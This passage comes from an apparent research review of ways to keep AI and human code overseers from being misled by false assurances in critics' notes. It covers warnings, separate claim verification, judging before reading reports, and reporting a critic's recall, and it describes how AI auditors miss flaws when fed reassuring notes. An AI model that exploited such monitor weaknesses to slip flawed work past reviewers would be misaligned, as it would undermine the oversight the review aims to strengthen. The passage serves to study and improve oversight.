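An instruction is the simplest remedy, but it has a poor record with AI overseers. Liu and Gao at first raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% by presenting each assurance as a claim to verify. On functions they hadn't used to choose the wording, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that earlier scores also pull AI judges' ratings toward them, and that a warning to disregard those scores didn't reduce the effect in the case they tested. But their scores were always below the pass mark, so they tested discouraging reports rather than reassuring ones, and the effect was weakest for code review.

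The warnings in the experiment by Shah and colleagues worked much better, at least for three of the four judges. One likely reason is that the judges already had the relevant texts in front of them, whereas Lijo's reviewer had to work to find an error. But the warnings also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 standards that had only been updated, as many as with no record, although the record was right about all of them. The judges seem to have stopped using the record rather than weighing it better.

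In experiments where people searched mammograms, even a strong warning didn't significantly reduce how often they missed unmarked cancers. None of the studies here tested a warning on developers reading an AI review.

### Checking each assurance separately

Liu and Gao had more success when a model first compared every claim in the notes with the code, in a separate request from the audit. The auditor then received the confirmed claims and a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 pairs not used to develop the method, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it under true notes. For a Qwen model, the gain was six points and could have been chance.

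Listing the refuted claims worked better in development than deleting them. A refuted claim shows the auditor where something may be wrong, and deleting it removes that information. The method doubles the number of requests. It also needs specific claims that the verifier can test, such as "the function checks the input's length before using it", rather than a general statement like "no issues found".

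None of these studies tested this procedure on people, but experiments on other tasks suggest that making answers easier to check helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with a task when the AI's answer was easier to check or the stakes were higher. An explanation that doesn't make checking easier can do harm. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI whether or not it is right.

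### Judging before reading the report

The remedy with the most support from research on people is to have them work on the task before they see the AI's answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites an experiment in which this reduced over-reliance but required more effort. Among the mammogram searchers, it reduced the number of missed cancers overall, but did not clearly reduce the number missed among cancers that had no box.

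Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers inspect code themselves before they see an AI review, but they didn't test that order. People and models raise different points when they work separately, which is one argument for it. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT matched only 10% of the 447 comments that human reviewers had made on 179 proposed changes. A developer who reads the AI's review first may never raise the points in the other 90% of comments.

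Developers may resist the change. At the company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that showed an AI review at the start with one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI review, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the code change was. The experiment measured their preferences but not the errors they found.

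Liu and Gao had an AI auditor judge each function without notes and then reconsider with them. This did little against false assurances, raising detection by about five points on the development set, compared with 13 for separate verification. Judging first was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, but combining it with verification didn't produce the sum of the two benefits.

### Stating what the critic checked and how often it misses

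A critic's report could also list what the critic checked and give its recall in tests on similar work. None of these experiments gave a human or AI overseer a critic's measured recall. Lijo's experiment comes closest for AI reviewers, since the reviewer that knew the true error rate searched enough to catch every error, but that rate described the drafts rather than the critic. An overseer given a critic's recall would still have to combine it with a base rate and a false-alarm rate, so a report might be easier to use if it gave the resulting chance of a flaw. The false 3% shows how much damage a wrong number could do.

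The closest evidence from people for listing what was checked is the news experiment, where "TRUE" labels on verified stories made readers less willing to share unlabelled false ones. But a list of examined passages could also make the overseer trust those passages too much. Coding agents that missed a bug had usually opened the file containing it, so "examined" is a weak assurance. A list of the specific properties the critic tested, with the lines it relied on, would give the overseer claims to verify. An experiment could give developers the same code and the same null critique, with and without such a list and a recall figure, and count the planted errors they find in the passages the critic left unmarked.
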